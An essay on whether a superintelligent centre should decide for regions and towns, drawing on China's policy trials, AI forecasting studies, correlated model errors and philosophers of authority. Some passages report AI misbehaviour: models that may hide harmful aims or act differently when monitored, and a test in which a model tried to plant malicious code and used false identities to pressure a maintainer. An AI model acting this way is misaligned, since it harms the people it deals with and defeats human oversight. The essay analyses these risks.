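China's central government has for decades organized trials of policies at selected "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2025) examines these trials from 1980 onwards. The figures here come from their 2021 working paper, which identified 633 trials, begun by 98 central ministries and commissions, in 19,812 government documents. The average trial lasted a little over two years, and 54 percent of the policies became national. The others mostly stopped spreading without any announcement.

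The commission that oversees many of the trials calls a balanced choice of sites its most important criterion. Yet in 80.7 percent of trials, the chosen sites were richer on average than those left out. Random selection would have produced about 50 percent. The bias was larger for the policies whose future was most uncertain, where the government had the most to learn.

Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to officials' careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, and those with the most to gain joined more trials. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, that ministry gave the province 29 percent more trials. The government also avoided holding trials in places with recent unrest.

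The chosen counties then tried harder than usual, spending about 5 percent more on the policy area under trial, such as farming or education. The increase was larger where leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. Other counties did not raise their spending in the same way when a policy went national.

A careful centre could have allowed for both problems, so Wang and Yang looked for cases where a trial site had been lucky. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on the terrain and the national interest rate, which have nothing to do with the policy under trial. If such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue, the policy it was testing was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Replacing a local leader with someone who had stronger career incentives also raised the chance. The government seems to have credited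 the policies with results that came partly from extra revenue and local leaders' ambition.

On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 percent smaller once it had spread beyond the trial sites. Places that resembled the trial sites gained the most from a new national policy.

A poor choice of test sites can make a policy look better than it would be nationwide, as a reform of county finances shows. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through the prefectures between them, and it reached 1,246 counties over more than a decade. Most of the early counties were rich. Richer counties benefited from the reform, but poorer counties grew more slowly after it. Wang and Yang estimate that it would have had no net effect if the government had applied it to the whole country.

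Their study doesn't compare China's results with and without trials, so it can't show that China would have done better without them. It also leaves out local initiatives that the central government never took up.

### Which faults a superintelligence would remove

A superintelligence would seldom mistake the effects of a windfall for those of a policy. It could adjust its estimate of the policy's effect if a county had just sold a lot of land or if the county's leader was hoping for promotion. Wang and Yang think the government could already have improved its estimates using facts on record. But adjustment works only for the kinds of places that took part. If no poor county tries a policy, its effect on poor counties remains a guess, even if a well-informed one.

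Choosing the sites by lot would remove most of the bias, and any statistician could have arranged it. The obstacle in China was that ministers and local leaders gained from choosing differently, and they would still gain if they had a cleverer adviser. A superintelligence could correct the choice of sites only if it made the choice itself or if officials couldn't overrule it. In China, sites assigned by the central government were closer to representative than sites where local governments volunteered, but ministers' favours to their old provinces came almost entirely through assigned sites.

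The extra effort would be harder to stop. Leaders who know their county is testing a policy want the test to succeed, and they could use AI of their own to make the results look good. The centre could measure their extra spending and allow for it, but effort that costs no money is harder to detect. The centre could also keep secret which counties were testing the policy, but that would be difficult if residents are supposed to notice it.

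### Forecasting a trial instead of running it

A centre with a good enough forecaster might not need state trials. Simulations of individuals predict poorly how one person differs from another, but a policy trial measures the average effect on a group, and recent tests suggest that AI predicts average effects much better.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a survey experiment, researchers show people different texts or questions and compare their answers. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how representative Americans would respond, and compared its predictions with 469 actual effects. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the study. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges, and did well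 even on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. But it consistently overestimated the effects, and its correlations were lower for 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once.

How people answer a survey is easier to predict than how a programme changes their lives. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials and asked for the size of each effect. To keep the models from knowing the answers, she used only results first made public after their training data ended. The newest model she tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

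Some of that error comes from chance variation in the trial results. After allowing for this, the model's average squared error was 0.0145, against 0.0383 for always predicting no effect. A trial that splits *n* participants evenly has an error variance of about 4/*n*, again in squared standard deviations, so the model's forecast from a plan was about as accurate as the result of a trial with 280 people. Adding the forecast to the result of a 1,000-person trial would cut the error variance by roughly a fifth.

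This comparison doesn't carry over to the table of states and counties, where σ measures differences between places, not people. Nearly all the papers Vivalt used report randomized trials. The two exceptions among the 39 she first collected studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are closer to what Brandeis had in mind. A law that covers a whole state can change wages, prices and politics in ways that a trial on a few thousand people doesn't reveal.

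Vivalt found that a few papers account for much of the squared error, so the models did worst where the results were most surprising. A state legislature would learn most from those trials. The models' ranges gave some warning, since they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. A centre could use such ranges to skip trials with predictable results and concentrate on the others. Vivalt draws a similar lesson for economists and asks whether they should take on more ambitious projects.

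As models improve, fewer policies will need a trial. But models will probably still need new trials to learn about new kinds of policy, just as the support-desk system needs new ideas from its agents.

### Variation without choice

Where forecasts aren't enough, learning still requires places to try different policies, but they don't each have to choose their own. Centralized governments have often varied their policies on purpose. Cai and Treisman mention a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in the previous five years and raised the concern that the government would run out of untouched areas for tests. In the Soviet Union, Leonid Brezhnev authorized economic experiments in some regions and extended the successful ones. Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture responded to dust storms that were stripping soil from fields. It sent agents to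 build research stations that tested better methods and demonstrated them to farmers. That effort grew into a programme of federal, state and local bodies that has produced hundreds of scientific papers.

Letting states choose their own policies makes the evidence worse, because the states that adopt a law differ from those that don't. A lottery would make the two groups alike on average. If Brandeis's laboratories were only a way to find out what works, a centre that assigned policies by lot would do the job better than the states. The case for letting states choose therefore has to rest on something else that would be lost if a centre assigned the policies.

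Consent is one such thing, and a centre could keep it by asking counties to volunteer and then drawing lots among the volunteers. If 600 of 3,000 counties came forward, the smallest detectable effect would rise from about 0.1σ to 0.23σ, which is still much better than fifty states can do. The results would strictly apply only to counties willing to join, and China's volunteers were less typical than its conscripts. A county could also volunteer without the consent of everyone who lives there, just as Oklahoma imposed its ice law without Liebmann's.

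Choice may also affect how well a policy works. Indonesian villagers were happier with a list of the poor that their own community drew up, and a county may take more care with a programme it asked for. An assigned trial measures how a policy works where somebody else imposed it. A centre that planned to impose the policy everywhere would want to know that, but a county deciding for itself would want to know how the policy works in places that chose it.

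A centre can also assign only the policies it has thought of, or at least been willing to consider. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced new policy terms through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 percent of the new ideas first appeared in local documents, partly because China has many local governments and one central government. Still, nearly a quarter of the local ideas later became national pilots or directives. Household farming, which replaced the collective farms, also began as a local initiative before it became national policy.

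A superintelligence could easily produce more policy ideas than all of China's prefectures, but it might not let anyone try an idea it expected to fail. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, find that the first counties to adopt reforms from below were usually on the political periphery. They suggest that weak supervision gave those counties room to take risks. A centre that could watch every county closely would take away that room unless it deliberately stayed out of some decisions.

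Supervision also changes which ideas officials develop. Luo and colleagues report that innovation improved a local leader's chances of promotion before 2013, and that prompt obedience to central orders did so afterwards. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. The industrial policies that came from above were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local industry, and some provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not cover their costs. A superintelligence would know where the wind blows and could avoid that error, but this knowledge would not give local officials a reason to propose anything the centre had not ordered.

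Finally, whoever assigns a trial will usually decide what counts as success. Wang and Yang judged China's policies mainly by economic growth, and Vivalt's models forecast outcomes that researchers had named in advance. Suppose a trial of school phone bans finds that grades rise slightly and that parents can no longer reach their children during the day. Two towns may accept these findings and still disagree about whether the ban succeeded.

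In Callander and Harstad's model, an experiment can improve how well a policy works, and the other district can copy the improvement, but the experiment can't change either district's ideal policy. If the ideals are far enough apart, the best outcome for the pair is that each keeps its own policy, even when one experiment has succeeded and the other has failed. A centre could order that outcome too, but it would first have to learn each district's ideal, which no trial of the policy would reveal.

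## Mistakes that reach every place at once

In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's ice case, Brandeis wrote that a state could try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country". This is a reason for local decision even if a centre would usually decide better than the states. If Oklahoma's licence rule had ruined its ice trade, Oklahoma could have copied any state that had never adopted the rule, but a national rule would have left no such state to copy. Brandeis feared that a national licensing plan for industry might bring "evils worse than the present disease".

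A correlated error is a mistake that many places make together because their decisions share a source. A very capable centre might make few mistakes, but all of them would be correlated errors.

### Fifty regions and one centre

Suppose a country has 50 regions and must choose between two policies, one of which is right everywhere. If each region has an independent 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly, 5 will be wrong on average, and the chance that most will be wrong is about one in ten trillion.

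Now let a centre that errs only 2 percent of the time choose for everyone. On average 1 region is wrong, but in fact either none is or all 50 are. Over 35 independent decisions, the chance that all 50 fail together at least once is

1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>,

which is about half.

Local decision therefore leads to four more regional mistakes per decision, but the regions almost never all fail at once. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the damage grows with the number of regions that are wrong together.

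| How the damage grows | Average damage, independent regions | Average damage, one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each wrong region | 5 | 1 |
| The square of the number of wrong regions | 29.5 | 50 |
| 1 if most regions are wrong, otherwise 0 | about one ten-trillionth | 0.02 |

The first row fits a decision such as when the school day starts. A bad timetable does about the same harm in one town whether or not other towns have it too, and everyone can change it the next year. The centre is clearly the better choice there. The other rows fit a decision such as which wheat to plant, if the wrong variety dies of a new fungus. If 5 regions lose their harvest, the other 45 can feed them and sell them seed, but if all 50 lose it, no region can help the others and the loss becomes irreversible.

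People often make the same argument about losses that compound, but there it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a mistake destroys a share *f* of what a region has, and the regions divide what is left equally before the next decision. In the long run, local decision leaves the country richer than the centre does only if

1 − 0.1*f* > (1 − *f*)<sup>0.02</sup>.

That requires *f* to be above about 99.5 percent. A centre that loses half of everything once in fifty decisions still does better than regions that lose 5 percent on every decision.

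The centre also does better if one region's mistake harms all the others, for example if a laboratory lets a dangerous virus escape. The chance that at least one of 50 regions errs is 99.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the centre. Brandeis assumed in his clause that the risk stays inside the state.

The figure of one in ten trillion depends heavily on regions making their errors independently, and real governments do not. They hire the same consultants, and American states now mostly copy states run by the same party. Suppose that some questions are harder than others, so that all regions' chances of error rise and fall together but still average 10 percent. If the correlation between any two regions' errors is 0.2, the chance that most are wrong at once is about 2.4 percent under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such cases. An actual federation may therefore be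 much less protected against widespread error than the example suggests.

### Fifty regions with one adviser

If all 50 regions ask the same AI model and follow its advice, they all go wrong whenever the model does, even though each still has the final say. Following the model is reasonable for each region. A region that errs 10 percent of the time on its own gains by following a model that errs 2 percent of the time, and it bears only a small part of the harm when the country loses variety in its decisions.

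Asking different companies' models would restore protection against widespread mistakes if the models' mistakes differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two collections of test results and a set of résumés, and found that they often agree even when both are wrong. As might be expected, two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87 percent of the time.

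The more accurate the models were, the more alike their errors were, which counts against the idea that better AI will bring more varied advice. The errors may be alike partly because strong models mostly fail on questions with misleading wording or a wrong answer key, where any good reader would fail in the same way.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If fifteen models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

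Forecasting gives a similar picture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left it at 0.78. Earlier research on people puts the correlation between forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, though for other questions. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging them multiplies the error variance by

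(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

Averaging across three people with *r* = 0.2 leaves 47% of the error variance, while averaging across the three models leaves 85%. The study calls the models "a single oracle with noise".

These are mostly older models answering test questions, and models may differ more when they act. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for central bankers, cites a 2025 trading experiment in which language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways and coordinated with one another less than simple learning algorithms did. But he also warns that a flaw in a widely used model would affect everyone who depends on it at the same time.

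### Errors of fact and errors of aim

A centre that wants a good harvest but plants the wrong wheat has made an error of fact, and its own records will show the failure. An error of aim occurs when the centre pursues something other than what the people it decides for want. For example, it might maximize tons of wheat when people also care about clean rivers and thriving villages. Its records would then show a success, and greater intelligence would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

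Brunnermeier gives an example in which nobody chose the wrong aim. Engineers train a trading system to earn good returns for the risk it takes, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-term bonds worked well in those decades, so the system may learn to treat holding them as the goal. If it does, it will keep pursuing that goal competently when rates rise, even though bonds then lose value.

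Errors of aim also persist from one decision to the next. In the 50-region example, the centre's factual mistakes are spread over its decisions. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that its aims are wrong, and the same aims guide all 35 decisions, there is a 2 percent chance that all 1,750 regional choices go wrong. The average number of wrong choices is 35 in both cases, but when the aims are wrong the country has no good years in which to recover.

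Past decisions can show how often a centre gets its facts wrong. Establishing that an AI's aims are sound is much harder, as attempts to do so for the company Anthropic's models show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severely harmful aims across most situations without the company's knowledge. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to cause trouble, the particular way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks two of the four make such aims only "somewhat unlikely". The four also provide less support together than they seem to if one cause could undermine several of them, and a model that hid its aims well might undermine most. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

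METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A superintelligence by definition would not have those limits, so this reassurance would not apply to it.

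The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. That study was about how much AI speeds up research, not about aims. Still, outsiders may have to choose between seeing the evidence and being able to show it to others.

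More access would not solve the whole problem. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of an earlier Anthropic report in March, and the two disagreed mainly about how well the tests of a model's aims would detect a problem, since the model might know it was being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. So anyone who put the chance of an error of aim at 2 percent would be guessing.

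### Decisions that people cannot follow

People in the regions might still catch a wrong aim if they could follow the centre's reasoning. Brunnermeier considers what happens when they can't. He calls understanding asymmetric when one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. Ordinarily, by contrast, one side in a deal knows something that the other doesn't, such as a used car's faults, but both know what a fault is. An AI trained on much of what people have written about themselves might predict people well, while people could not translate its way of deciding into any ideas they have.

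He illustrates this with a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move was so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it helped the program win. They couldn't tell whether the move was brilliant or a blunder until they had worked out its logic. A region that received a strange instruction from a superintelligent centre would be in the same position, except that it may take decades to find out whether a policy was good.

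Being unable to explain something isn't enough to cause this trouble. Drug companies sold aspirin from 1899, though nobody explained how it works until 1971. Doctors could still rely on trials, because a drug has the same effects whether or not anyone is testing it. But an AI can adapt to its circumstances, and in experiments designed to provoke such behaviour, some models have acted differently when they were given signs that they were being monitored. Brunnermeier notes that these experiments show this can happen, but not how common it is.

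The final say is worth much less to people who don't understand what they are approving. Brunnermeier observes that people who can't follow an AI's action approve it blindly, and that people who must authorize too many actions start to rubber-stamp them. Asking the AI for its reasons doesn't solve this. The health ministry could get honest orders from its clinics because it knew what a clinic would gain by lying. Brunnermeier argues that people know of no similar way to get honest answers from an AI, and that its account of itself comes from the same opaque process as its decisions.

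He presents all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for and thinks AI's advantages to finance will probably outweigh its dangers. The Go example also gives some reason for optimism, since commentators came to understand the 37th move and human players improved after AlphaGo's victory. A superintelligence might be a good teacher, though people would have to trust its lessons.

### Who would notice

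A failed national harvest would be obvious, but other losses are gradual. If a national policy cut economic growth by half a percentage point a year, the country would be about 14 percent poorer after 30 years than it might have been. Because every region would have the same policy, nobody could identify the loss by comparing regions with and without it.

Regions can catch the centre's mistakes without being wiser than the centre. In the 50-region example, when a region disagrees with the centre, the region is wrong about 84 percent of the time, so the centre would have some reason to ignore any single objection. But about 5 regions disagree when the centre is right and about 45 when it is wrong, a difference that a centre counting objections could hardly miss. This works only if the regions form their own views. If they all rely on the centre's model, none of them objects, whether the centre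 is right or wrong. People whom the centre can always overrule also have less reason to keep learning enough to object.

Brunnermeier describes an incident in which an independent person resisted an AI model. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of AI agents that had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards on hacking. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, but someone who had come to accept whatever the model proposed might not have.

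To keep such people available, Brunnermeier suggests running a slower market for human traders alongside the one that AI dominates. This would sacrifice some efficiency in normal times, as watertight compartments do in a ship. But it would keep human traders in practice, since a fallback that nobody uses soon decays. Cash was the only fallback when card payments failed during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

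A centre could guard against such mistakes itself, by requiring two models to agree before any policy goes ahead or by trying each policy in a few regions first. The table shows these safeguards in the 50-region example, assuming every model is wrong 2 percent of the time.

| Safeguard | Chance that a wrong policy reaches every region | Chance of this at least once in 35 decisions |
|---|---|---|
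| None | 2 percent | 51 percent |
| Two models that share half their mistakes | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Two models with unrelated mistakes | 0.04 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Trials that catch nine mistakes in ten | 0.2 percent | 7 percent |

This is a good reply for errors of fact. If the trials take place in 5 regions, an average of 0.19 regions end up with the wrong policy, compared with 5 when each region decides for itself. The centre could also combine trials with a second model, choosing models that differ from each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) could help with that choice. It looks at pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, and measures how often both models gave the same wrong answer. It reports that inferred differences in how models generate their answers predict this shared failure.

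A trial catches a mistake only if the mistake shows up before the trial ends and in something the centre measures. A wheat variety that succumbs to a fungus in its second year would pass a one-year trial.

Neither safeguard protects much against a mistaken goal. A trial of the wheat policy would confirm that tonnage had risen, and a model that recognized the trial could behave well until it ended. A second model would also approve the policy if the centre had told it to maximize tonnage. It could catch the mistake only if somebody outside the centre had given it different instructions and could publish its objections.

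## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

A centre might pass every test so far by knowing each town's needs better than the town does, keeping its promises, seldom erring, and wanting for people what they want for themselves. If Hayek was right that omniscience would leave little case for liberty, it would leave little case for local decision either. The economist David Henderson disagreed with Hayek in a post on Econlib (2017). Even if everyone knew all their future wants and exactly how they would use their freedom, he wrote, people without freedom would still be subject to government force. He also saw no reason to think that a government that knows what people want will give it to them.

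Good intentions would deal with Henderson's second worry, but the centre would still have the power to compel people. If it chose every household's dinner, each family might get exactly the meal it would have ordered, but only because the centre allowed it. Whether that matters, and how much, depends on what gives anyone a right to be obeyed.

### Commands that serve the people who obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He called his answer the service conception, because it allows authority only where it serves the people who have to obey. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for a command to bind someone:

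- She will act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tries to follow the commands than if she doesn't. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
- The ruler bases the commands on those same reasons.
- On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz called this the independence condition.

Raz held that a legitimate command, unlike advice, gives people a reason not to act on their own reasons for doing something else. Similarly, a captain who lets a harbour pilot bring her ship in doesn't weigh each of his orders against her own judgment about the rocks. If she did, she would sometimes overrule him when he was right, and would lose much of the benefit of having a pilot.

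Human governments meet the first condition unevenly. A drug regulator knows more about medicines than most patients, but less than some pharmacologists. A superintelligence would meet the condition for nearly everybody on a huge range of matters, from diets to bridges. If its aims were sound, it would meet the second condition too. The case against obeying it would then rest almost entirely on the independence condition.

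Raz includes that condition because he thinks people partly create their own moral world when they take up projects and relationships, which help to settle what is valuable for them. A woman who becomes a violin-maker acquires reasons to care about spruce and varnish that she would not have had as a dentist. A superintelligence might correctly predict that she would earn more and worry less as a dentist, but some of the reasons that count in her life as a violin-maker don't exist until she chooses that life.

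Raz doesn't reduce this to arithmetic, and on some matters he may have thought that no improvement would be enough. A rough calculation still shows how far intelligence can tip the balance. Let *L* be what a town loses through its own mistakes, *C* what it would lose through the centre's, and *A* the value of deciding for itself. The centre should decide if

*L* − *C* > *A*.

A perfect centre has *C* = 0, so the most it can offer is *L*. The town whose estimate of its tutoring needs had an error variance of 1 can't gain more than 1 from any centre. The argument for obeying a superintelligence weakens as it shares more of what it knows. If the town uses the superintelligence's advice to cut its own loss to 0.2, commanding the town instead of advising it can reduce the loss by at most another 0.2.

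The value of deciding for oneself is harder to find in a town's decisions than in a violin-maker's. Oklahoma showed no more respect for Liebmann's choices when it tried to stop him from making ice than Washington would have shown by doing the same. A resident on the losing side of a vote hasn't decided for herself, and even one on the winning side has cast perhaps one vote in three thousand. Raz's exception therefore protects personal choices much better than municipal ones. A town needs a further reason, such as that its people are pursuing a project together or that taking part is good for them.

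Raz also wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has a right to their obedience. A centre with excellent aims would then have no authority until people had good grounds for believing that its aims were excellent, and the attempts to assess Anthropic's models show how scarce such grounds are. Kirby finds that Raz's writings both support and conflict with this condition. Raz claimed that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgement, which is true only if their judgement led them to the authority. But he also described governments that may promote the good among citizens who disagree about what is good, and those governments couldn't meet the condition. Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, bases her criticism of the whole theory on this condition.

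Without it, Raz's account is open to an objection from the philosopher Scott Hershovitz, which *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats as one of the stronger ones. He objects that the normal justification thesis gives no reason to deny that a rational and expert dictator rules legitimately. A well-meaning superintelligent centre would be such a dictator.

### What makes you boss

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that expertise does not justify power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what should be done. He calls the inference that they should therefore rule the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

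Estlund argued in the online debate magazine Cato Unbound (2006) that if whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Estlund proposes that expertise justifies power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to people with a wide range of views, excluding the crazy and the vicious but including many who are wrong. He doubts that a claim on behalf of educated voters would meet this test. Researchers now know to correct for the race, class, gender and religion of the educated, but a reasonable person could suspect other biases that nobody has found yet.

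Estlund conjectured that no ranking of citizens into those who know and those who don't would be generally acceptable. A superintelligence would be a new test of his conjecture, because it needn't rank any citizen above another. Its forecasts would also have a public record, so a sceptical town might come to trust it on whether a levee will hold. But reasonable people may suspect that the system has the blind spots of the people who trained it. Estlund also stresses that political decisions are usually moral ones. A good record with levees wouldn't show whose fields a levee ought to protect, just as better data on consumption couldn't settle for Indonesian villagers what poverty means.

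The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, replied in *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are keeping it from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to boss others because one knows better, it is more arrogant to boss them without knowing better. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't a good enough answer to his question. Caplan thought it a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he called Estlund's test close to a circular defence of democracy.

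Caplan has a point, and it applies to Oklahoma's ice commission as much as to a national parliament. Estlund's test may also fail by its own standard, since reasonable people, including Caplan, don't accept it. A defender of majorities can reply that a vote counts everyone equally and asks nobody to accept that others are wiser. That reply is better than Caplan allows, but a national vote counts people equally too. If a nation voted to obey a superintelligence, the centre could cite that vote as the source of its authority, and a town that had voted against would be in the position of any outvoted minority. Estlund's argument protects people from rulers who appoint themselves, but it doesn't show that the voters should be those of a town.

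Other critics look for a way around the test. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that reasonable people couldn't reject rules that reduce the power of the ignorant but don't increase the power of experts. A national law might take responsibility for water safety away from councils that had repeatedly failed at it, without calling anyone else wise. But someone would then have to run the waterworks, and if the superintelligence were the only candidate, taking power from the councils would be little different from giving it to the superintelligence.

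Some arguments against rule by experts depend on facts that could change. Peter holds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise often falls short because nobody has sufficiently robust expertise on complex political questions. A superintelligence might have it. According to *Authority and Expertise*, experts also lack authority if citizens have reason to follow different experts, or if citizens find it as hard to work out what the experts require as to judge the matter themselves. Towns would face the first of these problems if superintelligent systems disagreed, but not if they agreed.

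### A school for citizens

The argument for towns in particular comes from people who cared about how governing affects those who take part in it. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought Americans learned to be free in the New England township. He wrote in *Democracy in America* that "town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science."

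People learned by taking part. A township had two or three thousand people, and every spring its voters chose a few "selectmen" to run its affairs. When the town needed a school, the selectmen called the voters together, explained the need, estimated the cost and suggested a site. They then voted on the site and the tax. Ten citizens could demand a meeting on their own plan. The town also had nineteen principal offices, including clerk, treasurer and road surveyor, and it fined anyone who refused to serve.

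Tocqueville admitted that local self-government had drawbacks. American towns neglected small matters of public order, and useful projects failed for lack of steady attention. He doubted that a central power could do better by managing every detail of a nation, because that much vigilance "exceeds the powers of man". A superintelligence would remove this doubt. But Tocqueville also granted, for the sake of argument, that a remote authority would govern villages better than their own people, and he still preferred that the villages govern themselves. An authority that protected him from every danger would do him little good, he wrote, if it also had absolute power over his liberty and his life. It would so monopolize the country's energy that nothing would be done whenever it was inactive.

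To support this, he contrasted the townships with parts of Europe where, he thought, villagers treated the church and the road as the property of a powerful stranger called the Government, and waited with folded arms for help when danger came. This was one traveller's impression of places that differed in many other ways, so it doesn't show how much of the difference the townships caused. He also thought that local freedom took a very long time to establish and was easy to destroy. If so, a country that handed its towns' decisions to a superintelligence would find it hard to reverse the choice.

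John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He saw local government as the chief instrument of what he called the public education of the citizens. People who read newspapers and attend meetings practise thinking without the responsibility of acting, but those who serve on a local body have to act for others, and "the thinking cannot all be done by proxy". Mill added that a country can more safely use towns as schools because less depends on how well they manage their affairs than on how well the nation manages its own.

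With AI, Mill's remark that people in local office cannot do all their thinking by proxy is no longer true. A councillor can now ask an AI to read the planning file, draft the speech and recommend a vote, and may learn no more than he would from reading a newspaper. So local office can educate people only if those who hold it do some of the thinking themselves, even when they no longer need to.

Myerson's work on honest reporting shows how much a trustworthy mediator could do, but he worries about who will end up with power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs over the internet during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be there in person. Motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and later networks made human brains more useful, so the twentieth century needed ever more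 literate people to run large organizations. He thinks this may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace the networkers, which would make large organizations cheaper to run and leave fewer people directing them.

Myerson concludes that AI could undermine vital political institutions unless countries reinforce their local foundations. He calls such predictions informed speculation, and the link from office jobs to democracy is especially uncertain. If he is right, local government will matter more as the school Mill described as AI improves, because fewer people will learn at work how a large organization makes decisions, and running a town will be one of the few ways left to learn it.

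### Mill's division of labour

Mill wanted towns to keep their power without being left in ignorance. He thought local councils were almost certain to know less than ministers and that they answered to a less informed public. But they had a more direct interest in the result, and only local people could watch what officials did from day to day. He wrote, "Power may be localised, but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralised". Mill wanted the central government to collect experience from every locality and pass on what one had learned to others that needed it. It would advise councils when they asked or when necessary, and make them record and publish what they did.

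The centre would also enforce general laws. Mill left paving and street lighting to the towns, but wanted the same rules for police, prisons and courts everywhere. Parliament would set the principles of poor relief, and local officials would decide who qualified. Mill would let localities mismanage their own interests but not damage those of others, and he wanted the state to step in if a local majority oppressed a minority. In extreme cases the centre could dissolve a council but not appoint a replacement.

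Mill gave principles to the central government because it knew them best, and details to the towns because they knew those best. Many people would want something close to this from a superintelligence, but not all of Mill's reasons would still hold. If a superintelligence knew both principles and details best, his rule would give it both. Two of his other reasons remain. One is that people look after their own interests better than a cleverer neighbour would, though this assumes the neighbour is less devoted to them than they are. The other is that making local decisions educates citizens.

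Mill thought people could be educated without being left to blunder. "It is but a poor education that associates ignorance with ignorance," he wrote. He approved of the French writer Charles de Rémusat's comparison of a government that does everything to a schoolmaster who does the pupils' work for them. Mill added that a government that neither acts nor teaches is like a school without a teacher. In a passage of *On Liberty* that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reprints, he wrote that a country should have as much central intelligence as it can without drawing too much of its activity into government, and he called this balance one of the most difficult questions in the art of government. A superintelligence offers far more of that intelligence and could be a very patient teacher, but it could also do all the pupils' work for them.

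### What a town does with good advice

Mill's arrangement does not settle how a town should use the advice. Suppose a council chooses between two options a hundred times. On its own it would choose wrongly ten times, and its adviser would be wrong twice, with the two sets of errors having unrelated causes.

If the council always follows the advice, it makes two mistakes instead of ten. It still has formal authority, but the adviser now has the real authority. If every town has the same adviser, they all make the same two mistakes. Raz would not necessarily object, since the council may have judged correctly that it does best by deferring. But the council now judges only whether to keep the adviser, and after twenty years of following advice it may not be able to judge that well.

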